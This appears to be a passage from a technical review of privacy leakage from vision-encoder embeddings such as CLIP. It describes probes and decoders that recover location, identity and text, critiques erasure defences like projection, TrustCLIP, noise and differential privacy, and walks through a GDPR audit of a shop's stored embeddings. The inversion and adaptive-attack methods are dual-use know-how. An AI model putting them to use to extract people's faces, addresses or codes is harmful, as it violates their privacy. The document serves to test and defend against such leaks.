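Locatelli and colleagues also found that a probe's success depends on what the model is asked to do. When LLaVA-1.5, which has a separate, frozen CLIP encoder, received no text prompt, the location signal weakened slightly as it passed through the language model. When the researchers asked LLaVA for the coordinates, the signal grew stronger from layer to layer. The prompt contains no information about the photograph, so the language model must have been making location information already in the encoder's tokens more accessible.

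A study by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, seems to show the opposite. They tested how well models could identify which of eight areas in and around Los Angeles a street photograph showed. A linear classifier on frozen CLIP features was right 38.5% of the time, while versions of CLIP with retrained encoders reached 76 to 82%. Lee and colleagues point out that this gap doesn't prove the frozen features lack the information.

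The frozen classifier probably also underperformed. Without any training on the areas, CLIP scored 39.0% when the image's embedding was compared with those of eight text prompts. That comparison is itself a linear classifier, with the text embeddings as its weights. A classifier trained on 6,359 labelled photographs should have scored higher if the image embeddings contained more information about the area and the training worked well. The retrained encoders' scores may be too high, because 80% of the test photographs were within 50 metres of a training location.

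Plots of the embedding space can be equally misleading. *GeoMetric* (2026) plotted CLIP-based features in two dimensions and found that photographs from different continents overlapped heavily. It warns that such a plot shows only part of the representation, so the overlap doesn't establish that geographic information is missing.

### Location as ordinary scene content

One could object that none of this is a separate leak. Palm trees, red soil and roof styles are ordinary contents of a scene, and an encoder that discarded them would be useless for describing photographs. On this view, a knowledgeable reader infers the location from the embedding, and no encoder could keep the scene while hiding where it is.

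The objection is largely right for countries and regions. Shi and colleagues examined the clues that Gemini listed when it located photographs correctly. The most common clues for coarse locations were the type of environment (80% of cases), vegetation (75%) and climate (75%), while those for locations within 1 km were signs (69%) and small street fixtures (66%). Many uses of an encoder don't require the wording of a sign or the shape of a bollard, so precise location may be easier to separate from useful content.

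The clues a model cites may not be what determined its answer, so editing the photographs is a better test. When Shi and colleagues painted over the clues, the share of GPT-5-mini's guesses that fell within 1 km of the true location dropped from 17.0 to 10.9%, but the share within 25 km dropped only from 48.4 to 44.0%. Most of the information about the city evidently remained in the rest of the scene, or in clues that the edits missed.

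Training also affects how easy it is to extract the location. Locatelli and colleagues compared two encoders trained on the same images, one with captions and one without. Linear probes predicted location better from the encoder trained with captions, although it had 600 million parameters and the other had 7 billion. Because the images were the same, their content alone can't explain the difference.

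To measure how much location information an embedding holds beyond ordinary content, a researcher could write a detailed description of each photograph, leaving out any names or text, and ask a strong language model to infer the location from the description alone. A decoder would predict the location from each photograph's embedding. If the two were equally accurate, the objection would hold for those photographs. If the decoder did clearly better, the embedding would contain location cues missing from the description, and the researcher could look for them by comparing photographs that share a description but come from different places.

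## Removing information and testing that it is gone

An operator who learns that an embedding leaks faces or door codes may try to remove that information while keeping what the product needs. Testing such a defence is harder than finding a leak, because the operator has to show that the information is gone, and a failed reconstruction isn't enough to show that.

### Projecting out identity

George and colleagues designed a projection to remove identity from general-purpose image embeddings. It starts from $n$ photographs of each of $m$ people. With $z_i^j$ as the embedding of person $i$'s photograph $j$, the averages are

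$$\mu_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_i^j,\qquad \mu=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i.$$

Averaging cancels much of the pose, lighting and background, so the differences $\mu_i-\mu$ mostly reflect who is in the pictures. These differences are the columns of a matrix $M$. Its singular value decomposition, $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, sorts directions in the embedding by how much the personal averages vary along them. The first $r$ columns of $U$ form $U_r$, and the projection is

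$$P=I-U_rU_r^\top.$$

The product $U_rU_r^\top z$ is the part of an embedding $z$ that lies along the $r$ identity directions, and $P$ subtracts it. For CLIP, the researchers removed 192 of 512 directions.

A linear reader computes a score $w^\top z$. After the projection, the average scores of two people differ by $w^\top P(\mu_i-\mu_j)$. If $r$ equals the rank of $M$, this difference is zero for any two people whose photographs went into $M$, whatever $w$ is. With 320 people and $r=192$, some of the difference probably remains for them, and a stranger's average may differ in directions that $M$ doesn't cover.

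George and colleagues write that the projection reduces linear access to "near-chance". Their CLIP results on CelebA-20 don't support this. The table shows how often a linear probe accepted two photographs of the same person as a match, at a nominal false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Test collection and training photographs per person | Before | After, projection fitted on the same collection | After, projection fitted on the other collection |
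|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-20, 1 | 16.4% | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| CelebA-20, 16 | 19.8% | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| VGGFace2-20, 1 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 13.0% |
| VGGFace2-20, 16 | 14.1% | 2.3% | 4.6% |

Chance is 0.01%, so 11.9% is still about 1,200 times chance. The projection did much better on VGGFace2-20, except in one case where the rate rose from 3.5% to 13.0%. A projection can't add information about identity, so either it made the remaining information easier for the probe to read or the measurement is very noisy.

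The encoders keep most of their usefulness after the projection. CLIP kept 98.3% of its original accuracy when classifying ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours. The copy-detection model SSCD kept 85.4% of its accuracy on that task and 95.0% of its ability to rank the right original first.

### Why a nonlinear reader may still succeed

Suppose one number in an embedding is $+1$ in half of Ann's photographs and $-1$ in the other half, but always 0 in Bea's. Both averages are 0, so $M$ does not capture the difference and the projection does not change the number. A linear score has the same average for both women, but the square of the number is always 1 for Ann and 0 for Bea. Removing the averages would be enough if each person's embeddings formed a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, but real embeddings need not.

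George and colleagues tested a small neural network as a nonlinear probe. With 16 training photographs per person, the network accepted 26.9% of true pairs for CLIP on CelebA-20 before the projection and 0.5% after it. The linear probe still accepted 13.0% after the same projection. A well-trained network should do at least about as well as a linear probe, so the 0.5% reflects a weak network and is not evidence of strong protection.

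Inversion couldn't test the projection either, because it rarely worked on these encoders even without the projection. After the projection, the attack success rate for CLIP barely changed with Bob or Vec2Face, and fell from 7.0% to 2.0% with ALSUV, which was tested on only 100 targets. Applying the projection to ArcFace embeddings would have been more informative, because attacks on those succeed most of the time. The researchers did not try this, and they acknowledge that the projection does not guarantee protection against nonlinear or generative attacks.

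Preventing every reader from recovering the attribute $A$ requires statistical independence, meaning that the erased embedding $\tilde z$ has the same distribution whatever the value of $A$. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that linear erasure ensures that no weighted sum of the numbers in $\tilde z$ correlates with $A$, while independence requires that no function of $\tilde z$ does. Some earlier methods applied a fixed nonlinear transformation and then erased linearly, but readers that are nonlinear in the transformed space may still recover $A$.

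Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder $e$ and a decoder $d$ to minimise

$$\lVert z-d(e(z),A)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(z),A).$$

HSIC measures dependence and, with a suitable choice of functions, is zero only when the two quantities are independent. The decoder receives $A$ separately, so the erased embedding $e(z)$ can drop the attribute and keep everything else. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together would give complete protection, but training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee either.

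Their proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. Identity in photographs violates this assumption, because each person tends to appear with the same hair and clothes and in the same rooms. Both studies worked with language-model embeddings and attributes such as gender, which have far fewer values than identity. In July 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* still described the general problem as "largely an open problem".

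### Training against a decoder

TrustCLIP, the defence that Athanasiou and colleagues propose, learns what to change by attacking itself during training. A small network modifies each vector in CLIP's token grid before anything else receives it. Training adjusts this network and a classifier to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}-\lambda L_{\text{rec}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error of pictures that a frozen IP-Adapter decoder reconstructs from the modified vectors. The minus sign rewards worse reconstructions. Once training ended, the researchers trained a new IP-Adapter on the protected vectors.

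They tested one version on photographs of 397 kinds of scene. Classification accuracy fell only from 83.4 to 82.8%, while reconstruction became much worse.

| Decoder | PSNR from CLIP | PSNR from TrustCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter, frozen | 13.58 dB | 10.62 dB |
| IP-Adapter, retrained on protected vectors | – | 11.04 dB |
| Convolutional network | 14.40 dB | 13.77 dB |

Retraining IP-Adapter recovered little of the lost quality. Squared error rose by about 16% for the convolutional network, a one-pass decoder, compared with about 80% for the retrained IP-Adapter. By PSNR, the convolutional network reconstructed protected pictures slightly better than IP-Adapter reconstructed unprotected ones.

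Athanasiou and colleagues count the convolutional result as a failed attack and conclude that TrustCLIP reduces the recoverable information itself. PSNR alone is not enough to confirm this, because nearly uniform pictures can score in this range. DreamSim, the perceptual measure, gives some support for their conclusion, since the distance between the convolutional network's output and the source rose from 0.36 to 0.45. But the distance for IP-Adapter's output rose from 0.21 to 0.80, so much of the protection seems specific to the kind of decoder used in training.

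The researchers also appeal to the data processing inequality, which rules out a gain in information but doesn't guarantee a loss. If a defence made the frozen decoder output photographic negatives, the pixel error would be very large, but a retrained decoder could undo the change completely.

The design of TrustCLIP leaves room for this kind of reversible change. In the version for scene classification, the network outputs

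$$\tilde z=z+Bh(z)+b,$$

where $z$ has 1,024 numbers, $h(z)$ has 512, and $B$ and $b$ are fixed after training. For any direction $u$ with $B^\top u=0$, this gives $u^\top\tilde z=u^\top z+u^\top b$. There are at least 512 such independent directions, so at least half of the directions in each vector pass through unchanged apart from a constant shift. They may hold little visual detail, but an attacker with the network's weights could read them directly. An attacker with pairs of original and protected vectors could also train a network to restore the originals, then apply an ordinary CLIP decoder.

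A less faithful reconstruction is also weak evidence that a particular attribute has been removed. A face detector found faces in 70.2% of reconstructions from CLIP but only 19.8% of those from TrustCLIP, yet a linear probe's score for hair colour fell only from 91.4% to 89.9%. Athanasiou and colleagues present this as useful information that the defence preserves, but it is a leak for someone who wants to hide their hair colour. The face result doesn't establish that TrustCLIP removes identity either, since reconstructions from unprotected CLIP already failed to match the person.

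Text in images also survives. In a vision-language model with a version of TrustCLIP, accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell only from 58.5% to 55.0%. The model could guess some answers without reading the text, but if it can still read signs despite the defence, a suitable attacker probably can too.

### Noise, rounding and coarser grids

Simpler defences degrade the embedding without learning what to remove. Zhou and colleagues tested three such defences on Gemma4's visual tokens, retraining both the decoder and the text recogniser for each one.

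| Defence | Access codes read exactly | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 24 | 96.7% |
| Random noise, a tenth of the tokens' standard deviation | 18 of 24 | 95.0% |
| Rounding each number to 3 bits | 19 of 24 | 95.8% |
| Averaging the grid down to 6 by 11 positions | 0 of 24 | 7.5% |

Rounding still leaves room for about three million bits, and a code needs only 26 bits. Random noise is independent from one number to the next, so a decoder can average much of it out when many numbers describe the same stroke. Stronger noise would eventually hide the codes, but it would also make the page harder for the model to read.

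Averaging neighbouring positions is much harder to undo and was the only one of the three defences that worked. The evidence that it removes the codes is limited, however. The attack failed in all 24 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 12%, with 95% confidence. It also read 9 of 120 characters correctly, when guessing would get about 3, so traces of the text probably remain.

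Coarser grids make it harder for the model to read text. Zhou and colleagues did not measure this effect, but in the OCRia-1 experiments described earlier, a document reader failed most tests on tiny text when it had few image tokens. An operator could still use the full grid internally and store or export only a coarse one.

### A guarantee for image descriptors

Pittaluga and Zhuang broke an earlier defence for the descriptors that phones send to localisation servers, then proposed a new one based on local differential privacy. The phone finds the entry nearest to each descriptor in a public dictionary and sends a small random set of entries that may or may not include the nearest one. No set is more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely to be sent for one descriptor as for any other.

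The guarantee holds against every decoder, but its strength depends on $\varepsilon$. The table gives results for a dictionary of 256,000 entries and sets of two. The middle column follows from their formula for the sampling probabilities.

| Privacy setting | Daytime photographs located within 25 cm and 2° | Set includes the true entry | SSIM of inverted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.1% | – | 0.688 |
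| $\varepsilon=16$ | 75.4% | 98.6% | 0.558 |
| $\varepsilon=12$ | 69.5% | 56.0% | 0.466 |
| $\varepsilon=10$ | 42.1% | 14.7% | 0.368 |

At $\varepsilon=16$, the phone almost always sends the true entry along with one decoy, so the formal guarantee offers very little protection. At $\varepsilon=10$, the upper end of the range that Pittaluga and Zhuang describe as common, localisation succeeds half as often as without protection. At night, the success rate falls from 50.3% to 3.7%. These figures depend on a dictionary built from photographs of the mapped city. With a dictionary built from general photographs, daytime success at $\varepsilon=10$ is only 19.3%.

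Even $\varepsilon=10$ allows an attacker to learn a lot. If all 256,000 entries were equally likely beforehand, each of the two in the set would have about a 1 in 14 chance of being the true one. The guarantee also applies to each descriptor separately. For a picture with 1,000 descriptors, the bounds multiply to $e^{10{,}000}$, which is too large to limit in practice what all the descriptors reveal together. The keypoints' positions remain unprotected, so they may account for part of the detail in the inverted pictures.

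### Choosing the attacker

A defence can appear to work because it disrupts the particular attack its designers tested. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, showed this for attacks that extract training faces from a classifier's weights. They kept the defended models and the face generator fixed, and changed only the attack's loss function and learning rate. This raised the attack's success rate from 10.5% to 69.2% against one defence that weakens the gradients such attacks follow.

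The result also depended on which classifier scored the reconstructions. For one model, a standard face classifier matched 43.0% of them to the right person, while a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes matched 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues studied extraction, not embedding inversion, but a defence for embeddings can seem stronger than it is for the same reasons. Sometimes an attack works without being adapted to the defence. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* reports that existing attacks re-identified at least 30% of users from face encoders that were trained to resist inversion and kept an accuracy of at least 80%.

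Designers should therefore test a defence against adaptive attackers, which are decoders retrained on the protected embeddings. At least one of these decoders should be of a different kind from any the designers trained against. Retraining exposes defences that only change the embedding's format, and using a different kind of decoder exposes those that exploit one decoder's weaknesses.

TrustCLIP came closest to meeting this standard, if the researchers trained the convolutional decoder on protected vectors, as their description suggests. They also tried a larger IP-Adapter, but it had been trained only on unprotected CLIP vectors, so its failure adds little evidence that the information was removed. George and colleagues tried several kinds of attacker, but none convincingly tested for nonlinear leakage.

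Zhou and colleagues' retrained attack showed that the noise and rounding they tested were not safe. They tried only one kind of attack, so their results don't establish that averaging is safe. A natural second attack would be to train a recogniser to read codes directly from the averaged tokens, without first redrawing the page.

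## Auditing a deployed perception component

Suppose a furniture shop has an app that lets customers photograph a chair or a lamp and search for similar products. A frozen CLIP encoder turns each photograph into a pooled embedding of 512 numbers, which the shop keeps with the customer's account for 90 days to improve its recommendations. The photographs often include people, living rooms and letters lying on tables. The shop states on its privacy page that it "stores no biometric data", and an auditor must check whether this is true. The figures for CLIP below come from published tests.

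### Writing a claim that can fail

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Its stricter rules for sensitive data apply when an organisation processes biometric data for the purpose of identifying someone. An auditor can test experimentally whether embeddings allow identification, but has to establish the shop's purpose from contracts, code and staff.

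The auditor therefore rewrites the shop's statement as a claim about what an attacker can do. An attacker who has another photograph of the customer and obtains an embedding that the shop stores, logs or sends can confirm that both come from the same person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. The attacker's test may wrongly match no more than 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers. This limit is the most lenient in the range that George and colleagues give for real face-matching systems, and the strictest is 1 in a million.

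The auditor also lists the private details other than faces in these photographs: the address on a parcel, the name on a medicine box, the layout of the room and the location of the home. Each needs its own claim and test pictures, because an embedding that hides a face may still reveal an address. The shop's statement doesn't cover these details, but a customer who reads it may well assume it does.

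### EU legal tests for embeddings

An embedding can be biometric data only if it is personal data, and that depends partly on who holds it. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice of the EU considered comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. An EU agency had passed these to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so attaching a name to a comment required additional information. The court held that such data are not always personal data for every holder. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

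The shop keeps each embedding next to an account, so the embedding is personal data for the shop whether or not anyone can invert it. For a company that only hosts the embeddings, whether they are personal data depends on the means it could reasonably use to identify someone, and an inversion test is evidence about those means. Even if the embeddings are not personal data for the host, the shop must still inform its customers, because the court judged that duty from the point of view of the organisation that collects the data, at the time of collection.

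According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, the test for a holder without identifying information is whether the risk of identification is "non-existent or insignificant". Neither term is a numerical limit, so the limit of 1 in 1,000 is the auditor's choice, and the audit report should explain it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July and invited comments until 30 October. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft uses three criteria for anonymity:

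| Criterion | Corresponding test for embeddings |
|---|---|
| No record is unique in the dataset | Look for embeddings that no other customer shares |
| Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record elsewhere | Match embeddings to photographs of known people |
| Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference | Train probes for attributes such as age or health |

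Almost every photograph's embedding is unique, so the shop's database fails the first criterion. Failing a criterion doesn't automatically make the data personal, but it does require further analysis. An audit that only tries to reconstruct pictures would miss links and inferences, which can be made without a picture.

The EU may still amend the GDPR itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The member states want to keep the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and add new wording on when someone counts as identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet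 agreed its own position, so an auditor in late 2026 should apply the existing definition and record the date.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 treats an AI model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. If the shop fine-tunes its encoder on customers' photographs, the weights will need a separate extraction test.

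ISO/IEC 24745, an international standard on protecting biometric templates, requires irreversibility, meaning that no one can recover the original biometric sample from a protected template. A successful inversion shows that a template doesn't meet this requirement, but failed attempts can't prove compliance, however many there are.

### Finding every exposed representation

The database is rarely the only place where an attacker could find embeddings. Zhou and colleagues point out that logs and caches can outlast the original request under weaker access controls, and that operators may pass intermediate data to plugins. An auditor should therefore follow one test photograph through the whole system and record every copy derived from it. The shop's system might contain the following:

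| Place | What an attacker could read there |
|---|---|
| Vector database | Pooled embeddings with account numbers |
| Link from phone to server | The pooled embedding, if encryption fails or ends too early |
| Cache for re-ranking results | CLIP's full token grid |
| Debugging logs | Token grids from failed searches, or the photographs themselves |
| Search logs | Similarity scores between the photograph and catalogue products |

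Each row needs its own test. Glytsos and McFee found that one audio encoder's reconstructions identified their sources almost four times as often when the embedding kept its frequency positions separate, so a safe result for the shop's database would not apply to its cache.

The search logs can leak information about a customer's embedding even though they contain no embeddings. CLIP is public and the catalogue pictures are on the shop's website, so anyone can compute the catalogue embeddings. An attacker with the logs can then work back from the scores to the customer's embedding, as the Bob attack does with reference faces. Exact scores for 512 products with linearly independent embeddings would determine it completely, while a log of the top 50 results would reveal only part of it.

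### Choosing attacks and recording their budget

The auditor should start with the attacks that take the least effort, because a success makes the more demanding ones unnecessary. Chhaglani used a measure that doesn't require anyone's name. For the shop, the auditor would run the test photographs through both CLIP and a face recogniser, then reduce each set of embeddings to ten numbers per photograph. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard method, then finds the combinations of CLIP's numbers that correlate most strongly with combinations of the recogniser's.

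Some correlation will appear by chance. With ten numbers on each side and 100 examples, as in Chhaglani's study, unrelated data would give an average squared correlation of about 0.1. Chhaglani therefore repeated the calculation with 100 random pairings of the two sets. A result well above those from the random pairings shows that the embeddings share information, but not that an attacker could use it to identify anyone.

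Next, the auditor trains a linear probe and a small neural network to match people, then trains at least two kinds of decoder. To simulate an adaptive attacker, the auditor should retrain the decoders on exactly the embeddings the shop exposes. Each decoder also needs a positive control on face-recognition templates and a null control with swapped embeddings.

A single standard decoder, like Glytsos and McFee's, is a good way to rank encoders. But the shop's claim is about what any reasonable attacker could do, so its auditor should adapt the attack to the encoder.

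The audit report should list the training pairs, queries and computing time used for each attack, including failed runs. George and colleagues, for example, ran one face-inversion attack on 200 targets, choosing from 1,000 generated starting faces and taking 100 optimisation steps. They warn that "negative results are not proofs of privacy", because the outcome depends on the generator and the budget. The budget also matters legally, because the SRB judgment, as reproduced by Lexploria, counts the cost and time of identification among the factors that decide whether someone is identifiable.

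### Fixing the pass mark on different people

The auditor needs photographs of three separate groups of people: one to train the probes, one to set the matching threshold and one for the final test. If only the photographs were separated, a probe could learn a person or a room from one photograph and recognise it in another. For the shop, all photographs from one household should stay in the same group.

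Results on the people used for tuning can be too optimistic. George and colleagues chose how many identity directions their projection should remove by setting a target for the share of true pairs that a probe could still match, and they gave 5% as an example. On the final group from CelebA, the linear probe still matched 11.9 to 15.4% of true pairs for CLIP. If they used the 5% target for CLIP, the projection worked much better on the people used for tuning than on new ones.

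The threshold group must be large enough to measure rare false matches. With one photograph each, 500 people give 124,750 pairs of strangers. If 1 in 10,000 such pairs falsely match, the auditor would expect about 12 false matches, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

The auditor should write down the threshold, the number of trials and the pass mark before the final test. A component that is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If its owner repeats the test on ten new samples and reports the best result, that chance rises to $1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$.

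### How many trials a claim needs

If each attack succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the true success rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 24 failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on an attack's success rate is 11.7%, and after 48 it is 6.05%. Zhou and colleagues' attack recovered none of 48 access codes from any of three models with vision encoders, so its true success rate on each could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a leaked cache of 100,000 similar pages would expose about 6,000 codes.

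Solving the same equation for $n$ gives the number of trials needed to support a claim of "below 1 in 1,000":

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}=2{,}994.2.$$

The auditor needs 2,995 trials without a single success. A convenient approximation is to divide 3 by the claimed rate.

For face matching, a rule of zero successes is too strict. The threshold accepts 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers, so even an embedding with no information about identity will sometimes produce a match by luck. The auditor can allow for this by testing more people:

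| Matches allowed | People needed for "below 1 in 1,000" | Chance that an embedding with no identity information fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 8% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 3% |

The auditor therefore tests 6,300 people and allows two matches. A larger test also treats a good product more fairly.

These calculations assume independent trials, but photographs of the same person are not independent, since a distinctive face may be easy to match in all of them. A common correction divides the number of photographs by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same person. For 3,000 photographs of 150 people with $\rho=0.3$, the divisor is 6.7, leaving the equivalent of about 450 independent trials. Zero successes would then support a limit no lower than about 0.7%. Using one pair of photographs per person avoids the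 problem.

Public collections can supply enough people for such a test. George and colleagues' CelebA subset contains 6,348 people, although they used only 80 in the final test. But photographs of celebrities are common on the web and may have been in CLIP's training data, so the auditor should also recruit volunteers who are not public figures. With a few hundred volunteers, the auditor couldn't confirm the 1 in 1,000 limit but could detect a much higher rate.

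### Applying the test to the shop

Published results suggest that the shop would fail at the linear probe. George and colleagues' lowest match rates for CLIP were 16.4% on CelebA and 3.5% on VGGFace2, which are 164 and 35 times the limit. However, those tests used aligned face crops, and a face in the corner of a furniture photograph may be harder to match, so the auditor has to test photographs like the ones customers send.

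Suppose the shop does fail, and responds by having the phone paint a solid rectangle over every face it detects before encoding the photograph. The encoder never receives the covered pixels, so the embedding can reveal nothing about them beyond what the rest of the picture implies. The remaining risk comes partly from faces that the detector misses. If the probe matches 16.4% of those and none of the covered ones, the detector may miss at most

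$$\frac{0.001}{0.164}\approx0.6\%$$

of faces. Measuring the detector's miss rate now becomes part of the audit.

The probe may still match people whose faces are covered, because it can use their hair, clothes or living room. To find out which, the auditor compares photographs of the same person in different rooms and clothes with photographs of different people in the same room. George and colleagues made the second kind of pair by swapping faces. If photographs match only when they show the same room, the embeddings link them by household rather than by face. The shop could then defend its statement about biometric data, but its embeddings might still fail the linkage criterion in the EDPB's draft.

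### What different levels of access allow

| Auditor's access | Possible tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | Every kind of probe and decoder, including searches that need gradients | Whether the live system uses the same weights and settings |
| Queries only | Probes and decoders trained on the auditor's own photographs | Gradient searches, and any caches or logs that the queries don't expose |
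| Stored embeddings only | Checks for unique records and links between records | Most inversion tests, unless the auditor can find matching photographs |

An auditor can't tell from the weights alone where the shop keeps copies. The auditor should also have the system's configuration and samples of its logs, and should send some photographs through the live app to check that it produces the same embeddings as the supplied weights do.

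An auditor who can only query the service can still attack the shop's embeddings effectively if the service returns them. Collecting 100,000 training pairs at ten queries a second takes less than three hours. If the service returns only product names, a failed attack is weak evidence that the stored embeddings resist inversion, because someone who stole the embeddings would have more information than the auditor did.

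The shop's database also contains embeddings of its catalogue pictures, and anyone can download the pictures themselves. The auditor can match each picture to its embedding and get thousands of pairs without querying the encoder. These pairs could be used to check whether the encoder is a known public model, or to translate the embeddings into another encoder's space, as Chen and colleagues did. Product pictures contain few faces, so decoders trained only on these pairs would be a weak test of whether the embeddings retain identity.

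### When a pass expires

A pass based on failed attacks holds only for the decoders available at the time. Later decoders may recover details from the same embeddings, as happened with colour in the deepest layers of image classifiers. EU law considers technological developments, and the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026) notes that the EDPB's draft recommends reassessing anonymised datasets periodically because AI may make re-identification easier. The shop deletes its embeddings after 90 days, but a thief can keep a copy for decades and try each new decoder on it.

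Results that don't depend on a decoder's weakness stay valid longer. If the phone painted over a face, a better image generator can draw a plausible face but can't recover the original pixels. The face detector's measured miss rate also stays valid as long as the detector and the kinds of photographs stay the same.

Changes to the system can invalidate a passing result much sooner. The shop should repeat the audit if it updates the encoder, accepts larger images, exposes a different layer or sends embeddings to a new partner. During an update, the shop may hold both old and new embeddings of the same photograph. An attacker who obtains both has at least as much information as either provides alone, so the auditor should test them together.

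Keeping the trained attacks and the test procedure reduces the work of a repeat audit. The auditor can reuse the test photographs only if the shop has neither seen them nor used their results to adjust its defences. Otherwise the auditor needs photographs of new people, as in the first audit.
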